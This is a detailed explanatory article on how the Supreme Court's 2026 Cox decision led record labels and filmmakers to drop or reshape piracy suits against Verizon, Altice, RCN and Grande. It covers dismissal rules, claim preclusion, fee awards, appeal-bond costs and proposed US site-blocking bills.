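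Van der Sar reports in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment* that Virtual Systems appealed too late, then asked the Seattle trial court in April 2026 to cancel the judgment, partly because of *Cox*. Judge Barbara Jacobs Rothstein refused later that year. She wrote that *Cox* "did not review or alter vicarious liability", so the judgment still had an independent basis. She also found that the company had waited more than five months without explanation, and that a later change in the law does not normally reopen a final judgment.

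The decision confirms that vicarious liability survived *Cox*, but it would have helped little with the claims against Verizon and Altice. Unlike an internet provider, a host can shut down the servers it rents to pirate services without cutting off a household's internet access. Pirate services may also choose a host because it promises to ignore complaints, which would link its revenue to piracy in a way the labels could not prove against Cox. Virtual Systems admits it used the phrase for its servers in Ukraine but denies it had a policy of ignoring complaints.

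No one tested that denial before the judgment. When a defendant fails to appear, the court generally accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations about liability as true, so DISH did not have to prove at trial why the pirate services had chosen Virtual Systems. Verizon and Altice were defending themselves, so the labels would have had to show a jury that the providers' customers had paid more, or stayed, because they could pirate.

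## What the dismissals do and why both sides signed them

The labels and filmmakers gave up their vicarious claims along with their contributory ones. In all three cases the parties used Rule 41(a)(1)(A)(ii) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets them end a lawsuit by agreement.

### Ending a lawsuit without a judge

The agreement, called a stipulation of dismissal, needs the signature of every party that has appeared in the case, though in practice the lawyers sign. Jeffrey Gould of Oppenheim + Zebrak signed for all 53 plaintiffs in the Altice case and, on the same day, for the labels suing Verizon.

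No judge has to approve the stipulation. *Notice of Voluntary Dismissal v. Stipulation of Dismissal*, a guide for lawyers from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina, describes it as a dismissal "without order of court". In a class action, a judge must check that the terms are fair to absent class members, but these were ordinary suits between companies.

The judges therefore had little left to decide in their later orders. The judge in the Verizon case dismissed it two days after the stipulation, and Judge Edward Kiel signed the RCN dismissal the same week the parties filed it, according to TorrentFreak. In an unrelated case, the Florida federal judge John Badalamenti (2023) called such a stipulation "self-executing" and told the clerk to cancel the remaining deadlines and motions and close the file. Such an order updates the court's records without endorsing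 either side's view of the law.

A plaintiff acting alone can instead file a notice, but only before the defendant answers the complaint or moves for summary judgment. The filmmakers filed notices in their 2022 suits against AT&T, Verizon and Comcast. Under the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 41. Dismissal of Actions*, which closely follows the federal rule, a dismissal is without prejudice unless the notice or stipulation states otherwise, so the plaintiff can normally sue again. But if the plaintiff has already dropped the same claim once, dismissing it again by notice counts as a decision on the merits.

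The Altice and RCN cases were both well past the stage at which the plaintiffs could drop them by notice. If either provider had refused to sign, the plaintiffs would have needed the judge's permission to drop that case, and a judge can attach conditions, such as paying part of the defendant's legal bill. The plaintiffs therefore benefited from the providers' signatures.

### What "with prejudice" bars

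A dismissal with prejudice counts as a loss on the merits under claim preclusion, the rule that a party cannot sue twice on the same claim. The rule also covers legal theories that the party could have raised the first time. If a former Verizon employee produced emails in which managers encouraged piracy, the labels could not use them to revive the claims they dropped. They probably could not sue over songs they had left off their list either, at least for the same subscribers and period, because they could have included those songs.

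Claim preclusion binds only the parties and others closely connected to them. BMG was not a plaintiff in the Verizon case, so it could still sue Verizon. Likewise, the filmmakers' dismissal does not protect RCN from suits by the labels.

The dismissals may not bar lawsuits over infringement that happens after them. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Lawlor v. National Screen Service* (1955). A poster business had brought an antitrust suit against a company that supplied film posters, settled it, and agreed to a dismissal with prejudice in 1943. Six years later it sued again, alleging that the same conduct had continued. The Court let the second suit proceed because the 1943 judgment could not extinguish claims that did not yet exist.

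The Court took the same approach in *Lucky Brand Dungarees v. Marcel Fashions Group* (2020), a long-running trademark dispute between two clothing companies. It held that Marcel's new suit concerned different conduct at a different time, so the earlier litigation did not stop Lucky Brand from raising a defense it had not pursued before. The Court explained that claim preclusion generally does not bar claims based on events after the first complaint.

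So if a Verizon subscriber shared one of the labels' songs in May 2026, the dismissal would not stop the labels from suing Verizon over it, but *Cox* would be an obstacle. It is less clear whether the dismissals bar claims over sharing that happened between complaint and dismissal, a period of 21 months for Verizon and 28 for Altice. *Lucky Brand* suggests that those claims survive. A provider could answer that the plaintiffs could have added them to the pending case, and that the Court in *Lawlor* used the date of the judgment as the cutoff.

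A change in the law would not revive the old claims. In *Federated Department Stores v. Moitie* (1981), several groups of shoppers lost antitrust suits against department stores. Some appealed and benefited when the Supreme Court changed the law in another case. Two plaintiffs who had not appealed sued again, but the Court held them to their loss even though the rule behind it had changed. The labels would be in the same position if the Court overruled *Cox*. If Congress made providers liable by statute, the new law would normally apply only to later infringement, which the dismissals do not cover.

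The dismissals also set no precedent, because no court decided a legal question. Another provider cannot use them to argue that the labels have already lost on whether a provider profits from piracy. That argument, known as issue preclusion, requires that the parties actually contested the issue and that a court decided it. The Supreme Court said in *Arizona v. California* (2000) that settlements ordinarily do not have this effect. RCN has told the judge in the labels' remaining suit that the other suits were dropped, but the judge does not have to give that any weight.

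### Who pays the lawyers

The last term of the stipulations, that each side pays its own lawyers, matters in a copyright case. Each side usually does so in American litigation, but under 17 U.S.C. 505 a court may order the loser of a copyright case to pay the winner's costs and a reasonable attorney's fee. Since *Fogerty v. Fantasy* (1994), defendants have been eligible on the same terms as plaintiffs.

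A provider could probably have asked for fees after a dismissal with prejudice if it had not agreed otherwise. In *Loeb-Defever v. Mako* (2026), a case about an architect's designs, the Fifth Circuit called such a dismissal "tantamount to a judgment on the merits" and treated the defendants as the winners. The Fifth Circuit also hears appeals from the Texas court where the labels sued Altice. The trial judge in *Loeb-Defever* had originally ordered each side to pay its own fees, without anyone asking, and the defendants could still seek theirs afterwards. Altice could not, because it had agreed to pay its own.

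Winning a copyright case does not guarantee attorney's fees. The Court in *Fogerty* listed factors judges should consider: whether the losing claim was frivolous, what motivated it, whether it was objectively unreasonable in fact or law, and whether an award would usefully compensate the winner or deter others. Supap Kirtsaeng, who had resold imported textbooks, won at the Supreme Court in 2013 and then sought more than $2 million in fees from the publisher. In *Kirtsaeng v. John Wiley & Sons* (2016), the Court held that judges should give substantial weight to whether the loser's position was reasonable, but must also consider the other factors and can award fees even against a reasonable loser. The trial judge then refused the fees again.

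That history is encouraging for the labels, who had also lost at the Supreme Court on a theory that lower courts had accepted. When they sued Altice in 2023, a jury had already found Cox liable for contributory infringement, and a Texas judge had let a similar claim against Altice go ahead. The Fourth Circuit upheld the finding against Cox before the labels sued Verizon, and the Fifth Circuit later upheld the same kind of claim against Grande. It would be hard to call the labels unreasonable for bringing these suits or for continuing them until the Supreme Court ruled.

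Altice would have had some arguments for recovering its legal fees. The Fifth Circuit describes fees for the winner as "the rule rather than the exception", and it does not accept that surviving a motion to dismiss proves a claim was reasonable. In a case brought by an architect, it also let the trial judge infer a bad motive from her decision to sue 24 defendants for hundreds of millions of dollars. Altice could have made a similar argument about the $1.6 billion the labels sought. But the architect had sued over copying that her own contract allowed, whereas the labels had notices of apparent piracy and a damages figure that followed from the statute.

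The filmmakers' motives were more open to attack, because RCN had accused them of suing for quick settlements and relying on a monitoring firm whose experts were invented. If the case had continued, RCN would have had to support those accusations with evidence.

Other courts have denied similar fee requests. Law360's *11th Circ. Denies YouTube Bid For Atty Fees In Copyright Fight* reports that an appeals court upheld a refusal to award fees to YouTube, which had defeated claims that it failed to remove pirated films. In the first case against Cox, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2017) denied Cox's request for fees from Round Hill Music, which had sued alongside BMG, but granted part of BMG's request for fees from Cox.

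A large fee award for work done before March 25, 2026, was therefore unlikely in any of the three cases, but the risk would have grown if the plaintiffs had continued. After *Cox*, a plaintiff pressing the same contributory claim on the same evidence could no longer cite the lower-court victories, and each new motion would have added to the legal fees a judge might order it to pay.

The legal bills were probably large. Cox is trying to recover more than $15 million from its insurers for an earlier piracy suit, according to Law360's *Cox, Insurers Battle For Early Win In Media Coverage Suit*, though that sum covers both the settlement and the defense. Altice had prepared for trial and had lawyers from four firms on its April filings, while Verizon, whose case was much shorter, had one firm. The labels therefore had the most to fear from a fee request by Altice in Texas, where the bill was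 probably bigger and the appeals court's standard was more favorable to winners.

### What each side gave up

The plaintiffs gave up claims nominally worth billions of dollars, but *Cox* had almost eliminated the contributory claim, and they had failed to prove the vicarious claim against Cox. By dismissing the cases, they stopped spending money on litigation, removed the risk of having to pay the providers' legal fees, and avoided new rulings on vicarious liability in New York, Texas and New Jersey.

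The last of these may have mattered most to the labels. Only one federal appeals court had rejected their view that subscription fees can count as profit from piracy, and another defeat would have made the claim harder to bring anywhere. They could not bring it against these providers again for the same infringement, but they could still bring it against others.

The providers gave up the chance to recover legal fees and win a formal victory. Cox won such a victory in June 2026, when the Fourth Circuit ordered the trial court to enter judgment in its favor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026). Verizon might have obtained a written decision that other providers could cite, since its motion to dismiss was already before the judge. But Verizon and Altice would both have had to keep paying lawyers to get a ruling, and Altice might have had to defend the vicarious claim at trial. The trade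 was a good one for a business that mainly wanted the case to end. Grande has instead held out for a formal win.

### Settlement or surrender

The parties gave no reason for the dismissals in their stipulations. Broadband Breakfast reported that both sides in each label case "told judges they had settled", and linked those words to the Verizon filing. But that filing, the *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal Pursuant to Rule 41(a)(1)(A)(ii)*, does not mention a settlement. The stipulation of the same title in the Altice case does not mention one either, although the parties state in it that they "have agreed" on costs.

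The article may have used "settled" for any joint dismissal. That is loosely correct, because the plaintiffs dropped their claims and the providers gave up any request for fees. Used this way, the word doesn't indicate whether a provider also paid money or made a private promise.

The wording of the stipulations doesn't show whether anyone paid for the dismissals. BMG, Universal and Concord ended their case against Altice in August 2024 with a *Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* on practically identical terms, which also didn't mention a settlement. Yet Altice described that dismissal as part of a paid settlement in a securities filing quoted by TorrentFreak. When the filmmakers dropped their suit against Grande in 2023, the dismissal didn't mention money either, but Grande's owner says it paid nothing.

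The best documentary evidence that *Cox* was the reason for the dismissals is the *Joint Motion for Extension of Time to File Status Report* in the Altice case, in which both sides asked for more time to "analyze the Cox decision". This shows that they were considering the decision, but not what they concluded or said to each other.

The timing supports the same explanation. The filmmakers and the labels had different lawyers, and their three cases were in different courts and at different stages, yet all three ended within two days. A problem with the evidence or a dispute with a particular judge could explain one dismissal but is unlikely to explain all three. *Cox* is the obvious common factor. Complete Music Update reported that music publishers suing the AI company Anthropic dropped their contributory claims with prejudice that same week, while continuing the rest of their case. The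 publishers also seem to have dropped those claims because *Cox* had weakened them.

Much of the other evidence repeats the same inference. Complete Music Update wrote that *Cox* was "presumably" why the labels dropped the Verizon case, and TorrentFreak reasoned the same way about the filmmakers and RCN. RCN later told the New Jersey court that rights holders had dropped the other suits "in the wake of Cox", but Van der Sar reports that RCN was arguing that the labels should drop theirs too. Music Business Worldwide asked all the parties in the Verizon case for comment and published no reply.

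Verizon's only reported response to the labels' complaint was a motion to dismiss, which does not stop a plaintiff from dropping a case by notice. If Verizon never filed an answer, the labels could have dropped the case without its agreement and kept the right to sue again. They gave up that right, possibly in exchange for something, but more likely because they thought it was worth very little after *Cox*. Their lawyers probably used the same form for both cases because they were ending them together.

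The plaintiffs are much more likely to have given up than to have been paid to settle. Verizon had little reason to pay when a judge would probably have dismissed most or all of the case anyway, and RCN's owner had already seen the filmmakers abandon one suit without payment. It is harder to rule out that Altice paid. Its case was nearly ready for trial, the vicarious claim was still pending, and the judge had accepted a similar claim in 2023, so paying a modest sum to avoid a jury could have made sense even after *Cox*.

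## The labels' cases against Grande and RCN, which did not end in April

Two of the labels' lawsuits, against the sister companies Grande and RCN, stayed open after the dismissals of April 2026. Both companies are part of Astound Broadband. The labels offered to drop the Grande case, but Grande refused because it wanted a judgment in its favor and the costs of its appeal. RCN wanted its case to end, but the labels had still not dropped it five months after *Cox*.

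### Grande's seven years without terminations

The major labels sued Grande in Texas in April 2017. The fullest account of Grande's conduct is in *UMG Recordings v. Grande Communications Networks* (2024), the Fifth Circuit's decision on Grande's appeal, written by Judge Stephen Higginson. Because a jury had sided with the labels, he had to recount the facts as the labels had presented them.

In the early 2000s, Grande disconnected a subscriber when it received an infringement notice and took further measures if the infringement continued. The private equity firm ABRY Partners bought Grande in 2009 and brought in another company to run it. In October 2010 the new managers stopped terminating subscribers for infringement. From then until May 2017, Grande only sent subscribers letters describing the complaint and advising them to stop. Its representative admitted at trial that Grande could have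 received a thousand notices about a customer without cutting off service.

Rightscorp, the monitoring firm from the BMG case, began emailing notices to Grande in 2011. By the time of the lawsuit it had sent more than 1.3 million, of which about 317,000 concerned songs in the suit. In a single year, it reported over forty subscribers for more than 1,000 infringements each, and one for nearly 14,000. A Grande employee wrote to colleagues that the policy had "no limits" and that some customers were on their 54th notice. Over the same period, Grande cut off every customer who stopped paying.

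In December 2015, Grande learned that a jury had found Cox liable over Rightscorp's notices. Grande counted the notices it had received itself but kept its policy, and it resumed terminating customers only after the labels sued. Cox had done more than Grande, although it allowed thirteen strikes and habitually reactivated customers.

The trial court dismissed the labels' vicarious claim in 2018 and later ruled that Grande could not use the safe harbor. Neither side challenged those rulings on appeal. That left only the contributory claim, so the labels had no other claim to rely on after *Cox*.

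### The 2022 verdict

The trial ran from October 12 to November 1, 2022. Grande's main defense was that Rightscorp's evidence of piracy was unreliable. The labels relied on downloaded files as well as notices. Rightscorp had gone back to Grande's subscribers and downloaded at least one complete copy of each song. The labels' trade association then ran the files through Audible Magic, a program that compares audio with a database of authentic recordings. One of the labels' experts put its error rate at about one in three billion, and Grande offered nothing to rebut this. Employees of the labels also listened to a random sample of fifty downloads and recognized their companies' recordings.

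After a day and a half, the ten jurors found Grande liable for willful contributory infringement of 1,403 recordings. They awarded $33,333 per recording, or $46,766,200 in total. The labels then asked for over $12 million more in legal fees and interest, according to TorrentFreak's *Major Labels Want ISP to Pay Additional $12 Million*.

On appeal, Grande dropped its argument that the evidence of piracy was unreliable and argued instead that the labels should have put the songs themselves into evidence so that the jurors could compare the originals with the copies. The Fifth Circuit answered that Audible Magic had already made the comparison.

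### How the Fifth Circuit upheld liability

Grande's central argument on appeal was that the Supreme Court had recognized only two kinds of contributory infringement, almost exactly the two that Justice Thomas accepted in *Cox* about eighteen months later.

The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument on October 9, 2024. The court had accepted in 1999 that a company could be liable for knowingly making a material contribution to infringement, and a three-judge panel must follow that precedent unless the Supreme Court or the full Fifth Circuit has overruled it. Higginson did not think the Supreme Court had. He wrote that the Betamax and *Grokster* cases concerned products, while Grande had a continuing relationship with its subscribers and knew what particular accounts were doing. Ochoa later criticized Thomas for not addressing the same distinction.

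Higginson also rejected the comparison with *Twitter v. Taamneh*, because Grande's subscribers had used its connections directly to share the songs. Verizon had made the same comparison a month earlier to the judge in its own case in New York.

The trial judge had told the jurors they could hold Grande liable if it could have taken "basic measures" against further infringement but intentionally kept providing access. Grande said this allowed a verdict against a company that had done nothing culpable. The panel thought the instruction helped Grande, because it protected any provider with no practical means of stopping infringement from liability. Grande had such a means, since it routinely disconnected customers for not paying. Grande's supporters called termination a "draconian overreaction", but the panel left the jury to decide whether it was.

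Higginson conceded that Grande had made "several strong arguments" and that the jury instruction was "a closer question". Those concessions mattered more after the Supreme Court agreed with Grande's reading of the law.

### One award for each album

Grande won on damages. The trial judge had treated each of the 1,403 recordings as a separate work with its own award. Grande argued that recordings from the same album should share one award, no matter how many of them subscribers had copied.

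Under 17 U.S.C. 504(c)(1), all the parts of a compilation count as one work when a court sets statutory damages. The labels conceded that an album is a compilation. Their registrations also counted against them, because many gave the album's title as the title of the work or described the recordings as a collective work. Nearly all the registrations also listed the recordings as "works made for hire". The artists were not the labels' employees, so the labels could claim work-for-hire status only if the work was a compilation or a collective work.

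If subscribers share every song on a twelve-song album and the jury finds the infringement willful, the maximum statutory damages are $150,000 under the Fifth Circuit's rule, which counts the album as one work. If each song counted separately, the maximum would be 12 × $150,000, or $1.8 million.

Most appeals courts that have considered the question disagree with the Fifth Circuit. Five of them ask whether each part of a compilation has independent economic value, which a song sold on its own usually has. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, asks whether the copyright owner issued the songs separately, for example as singles. The Copyright Alliance, a group that supported the labels, warned that the Fifth Circuit's stricter rule would threaten some copyright owners' livelihoods. Higginson told the group to take the argument to Congress. His reading fits the statute's words better than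 the alternatives, although it values a song that anyone can buy or pirate separately as a fraction of an album.

Grande asked the panel to cut the award to $22,066,446, which is $33,333 for each of 662 works. The judges refused because Grande had not made this request in the trial court and no jury had determined the number of works, and they ordered a new trial on damages. A lower count would not have guaranteed a lower award, since 662 works at $150,000 each come to $99.3 million, more than twice the original award.

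The ruling also weakened the $1.6 billion figure in the Altice case, because the Fifth Circuit's decisions bind the Texas court where the labels had sued. If the 6,700 recordings in that case had been reduced to works in the same proportion as in Grande's count, they would have counted as about 3,160 works, and the maximum damages for them would have fallen from about $1 billion to about $474 million. This is only an illustration, because no court accepted Grande's count and the albums in the two cases differed.

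The album rule has been in doubt since the Supreme Court vacated the judgment that contained it. A vacated decision normally no longer binds lower courts, but *Cox* did not concern how to count works, so the Fifth Circuit could adopt the same rule again.

### What the Supreme Court vacated

Grande asked the Supreme Court to hear its case in March 2025, and the justices did not act on it until they had decided *Cox*. On April 6, 2026, in *Grande Communications Networks v. UMG Recordings* (2026), they vacated the Fifth Circuit's judgment and told that court to reconsider it in light of *Cox*. They also ordered the labels to pay Grande $300 in costs. The order contains no analysis of Grande's conduct.

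The Fifth Circuit threw out the $46.8 million award when it decided the appeal in 2024, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Sends Grande Case Back to Fifth Circuit After Cox* (2026) noted. Some reports wrongly said the Supreme Court canceled it. Broadband Breakfast's *Supreme Court Vacates Copyright Decision Against Astound Subsidiary* said the justices threw out a 2023 Fifth Circuit decision upholding the penalty, and TorrentFreak made a similar mistake in its report on the Verizon and Altice dismissals. The date of the Fifth Circuit's ruling mattered in the argument over costs, because Grande had no damages award to pay from October 2024.

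### The letters of July 29, 2026

At Grande's request, the Fifth Circuit asked both sides for short letters on the effect of *Cox*. They filed them on the same day.

The labels' lawyer, Paige Amstutz, wrote in *Appellees/Cross-Appellants’ Supplemental Letter Brief* (2026) that her clients did not intend to keep litigating the merits. They had offered to dismiss the case with prejudice, with each side paying its own costs, the same terms Verizon and Altice had accepted in April. According to Amstutz, Grande declined because it hoped to recover the cost of a bond.

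Amstutz asked the Fifth Circuit to vacate the trial court's judgment and send the case back, which she described as the normal practice after the Supreme Court changes the law. She stressed that the change was abrupt, and quoted the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, calling the decision "cataclysmic". This helped the labels on costs, since a plaintiff is harder to blame for relying on the old law if nobody could have expected the new one.

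Grande Communications' *Letter Brief regarding Impact of Supreme Court’s Decision in Cox Communications* (2026) asked the Fifth Circuit to decide the case itself, in Grande's favor. It argued that the labels could not win under *Cox* because they had never tried to prove inducement. The labels' lawyer had told the jury in closing arguments that the plaintiffs "don't need to prove inducement or encouragement of infringement", and the labels had later told the Fifth Circuit that it need not consider inducement.

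Grande said two rules prevented the labels from changing their argument. Judicial estoppel stops a party from winning with one position and then adopting the opposite one. Under forfeiture, a party generally cannot raise a theory on appeal that it left out at trial.

Both points are sound, but they answer an argument the labels had already said they would not make. They are more useful as reasons against sending the case back. A trial judge can hardly reconsider a claim the plaintiffs have stopped pursuing, so the labels' promise not to litigate undercuts their own request. The Fourth Circuit had ordered judgment for Cox in June 2026, but it was acting on an outright reversal by the Supreme Court.

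Grande was less convincing when it said that everything the Supreme Court had written about Cox's conduct applied equally to its own. Thomas credited Cox with warnings, suspensions and terminations, while Higginson found that Grande did nothing beyond sending letters for nearly seven years. Grande's lawyers cited trial testimony that the company had also suspended and terminated customers. They also argued that a provider does not have to discourage piracy as long as it does not encourage it. That argument is probably right under *Cox*, so Grande's inaction should not prevent it from winning.

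### The bond that delayed payment

A plaintiff who wins at trial can normally start collecting the money while the defendant appeals. The defendant can prevent this by posting a supersedeas bond, in which another company guarantees to pay the judgment if the appeal fails. The guarantor charges premiums, which it does not refund even if the defendant wins the appeal.

The trial court ordered Grande to secure a bond for the full $46.8 million. Grande told the labels' lawyers that the premiums cost roughly $4 million, or about 8.5 percent of the bond. Amstutz said Grande had never substantiated this figure. TorrentFreak's *Record Labels Offer to Abandon $46.8 Million Piracy Case Against Grande* notes that Grande's own letter does not mention an amount.

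### Why the form of the ending decides who pays

Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 39 determines which side pays the costs of an appeal. These costs include bond premiums but not lawyers' fees, which Grande wants the trial court to consider separately. Grande is the appellant, since it appealed the verdict, and the labels are the appellees. The current version of the rule, which the Supreme Court (2025) adopted with effect from December 1, 2025, sets these defaults:

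| What the Fifth Circuit does | Who pays the appeal costs | Who ends up paying for Grande's bond |
|---|---|---|
| Dismisses the appeal | Grande | Grande |
| Affirms the trial court's judgment | Grande | Grande |
| Reverses the judgment | The labels | The labels |
| Vacates it, modifies it or affirms only part of it | Each side pays its own | Grande |

Grande would owe no damages whether the court reversed or vacated the judgment against it, but the choice could be worth $4 million. The labels therefore asked the court to vacate the judgment, while Grande asked for a ruling in its favor, with costs under the provision for reversals. When the Fifth Circuit affirmed one part of the judgment and vacated another in October 2024, it told each side to pay its own costs.

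The defaults apply unless the parties agree or the court orders otherwise. Amstutz therefore asked the Fifth Circuit, as a fallback if it reversed, to order each side to pay its own costs or to let the trial judge decide who should pay and how much.

The labels had to make these requests to the appeals court because the Supreme Court held in *City of San Antonio v. Hotels.com* (2021) that the appeals court decides how to divide the costs of an appeal. A trial judge cannot change that division unless the appeals court has delegated the decision. San Antonio had won a judgment over hotel taxes against several online travel companies, which posted a bond while they appealed. The companies eventually won, and the city faced a bill of more than $2 million for the bond. According to SCOTUSblog, the city asked the trial judge to reduce the bill, but he followed Fifth Circuit precedent and held that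 he had no discretion to do so. The Supreme Court agreed in an opinion by Justice Alito.

So if the Fifth Circuit reverses the judgment and does not mention costs, the labels will owe those costs by default. The labels could still dispute the amount in the trial court, but they could not ask the judge to split it on grounds of fairness.

### The labels' objections to the bill

The labels' most concrete complaint is that Grande waited too long to seek the bond's release. The bond guaranteed an award that the Fifth Circuit threw out on October 9, 2024. Grande did not ask the labels to agree to end the bond until July 2025, or ask the trial court until August 29. The court released the bond four days later. Grande called the premiums "significant" in its request, and Amstutz said Grande never explained the delay.

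This objection seems fair, but it applies to only about eleven months. If Grande took out the bond soon after the trial court entered judgment in January 2023 and paid at a steady rate, those months account for about a third of the premiums, or $1.4 million. Grande could still claim about $2.6 million for the period when the award was in force.

Amstutz also argued that it would be unfair to reward Grande, a wealthy company that had failed to persuade the jury, the trial judge or the Fifth Circuit and was rescued by another provider's appeal. But Grande had told the Fifth Circuit that there were only two routes to contributory liability well before the Supreme Court reached the same conclusion. It lost at that stage because the judges followed a precedent that turned out to be wrong. A defendant in that position has a reasonable claim to the cost of its appeal, even if the plaintiffs also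 had good grounds for relying on the old law.

The labels' most ambitious argument is that courts have no power to shift bond premiums at all. Two statutes, 28 U.S.C. 1821 and 1920, list the litigation costs that a losing party may have to pay, and neither includes bond premiums. In *Rimini Street v. Oracle* (2019), the Supreme Court held that courts cannot go beyond those lists without express authority from Congress. Amstutz argued that Rule 39 does not supply that authority because it is a rule of procedure, not a statute.

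If a court accepted this argument, Grande would get nothing for the bond. Alito gave it some support by noting in a footnote that section 1920 does not list the premiums, but San Antonio still had to pay them. In Grande's favor, Congress gave the Supreme Court the power to make the appellate rules and receives them before they take effect. Amstutz acknowledged that the Fifth Circuit had never decided the question and proposed that the trial judge consider it first.

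Finally, the labels wanted to deduct money they said Grande owed them. Grande had earlier tried to exclude a report by one of their experts. The trial court called the motion "meritless" and ordered Grande to reimburse the labels for the lawyers' fees and expert costs that the motion had caused. The labels put the expert costs at $191,618. They have not collected the money because the court postponed their request in January 2025 while the litigation continued. The deduction would take less than 5 percent off a $4 million bill.

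Grande has the better argument for a judgment in its favor, since neither side wants another trial. It is harder to predict who will pay for the bond, because the Fifth Circuit can depart from the default in either direction. Music Business Worldwide's *After Cox ruling, record labels offer to walk away* noted that the court could also end the case outright or leave the costs to the trial court. Van der Sar reported in early September 2026 that the case was still formally open, and no decision appears to have been reported since.

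### The labels' suit against RCN

Seventeen record companies, including Universal, Sony and Warner, sued RCN in August 2019. They accused RCN of knowingly contributing to infringement by its subscribers, including thousands of repeat infringers, and of profiting substantially from it, according to JURIST's *Record labels file suit against internet service provider RCN* (2019). They also sued a management firm that they said partly owned RCN and set its policies.

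RCN asked the New Jersey court to dismiss the case a month after the Virginia jury awarded the labels $1 billion against Cox. TorrentFreak's *Internet Provider RCN Asks Court to Dismiss Piracy Liability Lawsuit* reports that RCN began by noting that the labels did not accuse it of hosting infringing material.

The court ruled mostly for the labels in 2020. According to the summary of the decision in Loeb & Loeb's *UMG v. RCN Telecom* (2020), the labels had alleged that RCN received millions of notices about repeated infringement and did not suspend or terminate the accounts. The judge found these allegations sufficient for both the contributory and the vicarious claim, but dismissed the claims against one of RCN's owners. The labels therefore kept their vicarious claim against RCN, although they had lost the one against Grande.

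The case then stalled well before trial. Each side in a lawsuit normally collects the other's documents and then takes depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath. In May 2022, Magistrate Judge Tonianne Bongiovanni, who also handled the filmmakers' suit against RCN, put all depositions of fact witnesses on hold until the parties had finished exchanging documents. They still had not finished four years later, after at least 20 letters to the court about the exchange of evidence.

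Van der Sar reports that the main obstacle was a dispute over whether legal privilege covered RCN's internal records about the DMCA. Privilege typically lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers but not ordinary business records, so the two sides in such a case can argue at length about which documents count as legal advice.

### RCN's motion to end the case

RCN told the New Jersey court about *Cox* in April 2026, but the labels kept the suit going while dropping those against Verizon and Altice. Around September 1, RCN asked the court to reconsider its 2020 ruling and dismiss the complaint with prejudice. A judge can revisit such a ruling any time before final judgment, and a change in the law is an accepted reason to do so.

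On the contributory claim, RCN argued that the suit was "virtually identical" to the one against Cox. The labels will have trouble answering this because five weeks earlier, Amstutz had told the Fifth Circuit on behalf of the major labels that *Cox* eliminated material contribution as a separate basis for holding internet providers liable.

The labels could try to allege inducement against RCN instead. That would be easier than in the Grande case, because they have not yet told a jury that inducement is irrelevant, and the hold on depositions has kept them from questioning RCN's employees. But they would first need facts suggesting that RCN had promoted piracy, and the allegations that the court accepted in 2020 were about its failure to disconnect people.

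RCN's argument against the vicarious claim is weaker. It relied on the Fourth Circuit's ruling about flat monthly fees, which does not bind the New Jersey court. Judges in that court have twice let vicarious claims against RCN go ahead, once in this case and once in the filmmakers' case. The judge could therefore dismiss the contributory claim and keep the vicarious one.

RCN also told the court that the labels never meant to take the case to trial and had filed it in 2019 as leverage in settlement talks with Grande. It said they were keeping the case going because they now seemed to believe RCN "might be willing to pay money" to avoid a ruling on the privileged records.

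These are accusations by a defendant trying to get a case dismissed. They fit some of the known facts, since the two providers are sister companies and the suit has barely moved for years. But Bongiovanni put the depositions on hold, and the privilege dispute arose because RCN withheld records as well as because the labels demanded them. The labels also had an ordinary reason to want RCN's internal records, because similar material had helped them persuade a jury against Cox. The *Cox* decision has made such records much less useful for the contributory claim.

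The labels may also be keeping the RCN suit to bargain over Grande's bond, by offering to drop the suit if Grande gives up its claim to the $4 million. Nothing in the July 29 letters suggests this, but it would explain why the labels offered to drop only one of the two cases.

RCN overstated its position when it told the court that rights holders had dismissed every other suit of this kind after *Cox*. The Grande case was still open because Grande, RCN's sister company, had turned down a dismissal.

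The labels had not responded to RCN's motion when Van der Sar reported on it in early September 2026. No response or ruling appears to have been reported since.

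## What rights holders have turned to since

Rights holders now look mainly to Congress for help against online piracy in the US. Two bills pending in December 2026 would let a judge order internet providers to block foreign pirate websites. Neither bill would make providers liable for their subscribers' piracy, so they would not revive the claims that the labels dropped against Verizon and Altice.

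### The two site-blocking bills

The film industry wanted site blocking long before *Cox*, and the filmmakers had asked for it in their suit against RCN. Congress shelved an earlier blocking bill, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), in 2012. Van der Sar's *Rep. Issa Files Competing U.S. Pirate Site Blocking Bill* reports that lawmakers did not return to the idea until January 2025, when Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, introduced the Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act. That summer, senators released their own draft, the *Block BEARD Act of 2025* (Office of Thom Tillis, 2025). Representative Issa was working on a third proposal, and EFF wrote in its review of the year that none of the three had moved far beyond its press release.

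*Cox* gave supporters of a law to block pirate sites a new argument. Less than two weeks later, PYMNTS's *Congress Eyes Unified Pirate Site-Blocking Bill After Supreme Court Copyright Decision* (2026) reported "fresh urgency" in Congress for such a law.

Representative Darrell Issa, the California Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on intellectual property, introduced the American Copyright Protection Act (H.R. 10364) in mid-September 2026. A rival bill, the DEFEND IP Act, followed on September 24, according to *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Zoe Lofgren's office. The DEFEND IP Act merges Lofgren's earlier bill with the Senate draft.

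Under both bills, a rights holder would go to federal court twice, first to ask the court to designate a foreign website as a piracy site. Van der Sar explains in *Unified U.S. Site Blocking Bill Targets ISPs and DNS Resolvers* that a site qualifies under the DEFEND IP Act if it is primarily designed for piracy, if it has no other commercially significant purpose, or if someone intentionally markets it as a place to find pirated works. The site's operator would have 20 days to respond, but the judge would not have to wait for an answer.

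The rights holder would then ask the same judge to order particular companies to block the site. The judge would have to consider whether blocking is technically feasible and effective, and whether a less burdensome option exists. An order would last a year, and the rights holder could renew it or have it updated if the site moved to a new address.

Much like the test in *Cox*, the definition of a piracy site depends on whether a service has a commercially significant lawful use and whether anyone promotes it for piracy. But the judge would apply these questions to the website rather than the internet provider. A site like The Pirate Bay would probably fail this test, which Verizon passes easily.

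Both bills also cover DNS resolvers, the servers that look up the numerical address behind a website's name. Most people use their internet provider's resolver, but anyone can avoid a block set only there by switching to a public resolver, such as Google's or Cloudflare's. Issa's bill also covers virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a customer's traffic and send it through another server, often in a different country.

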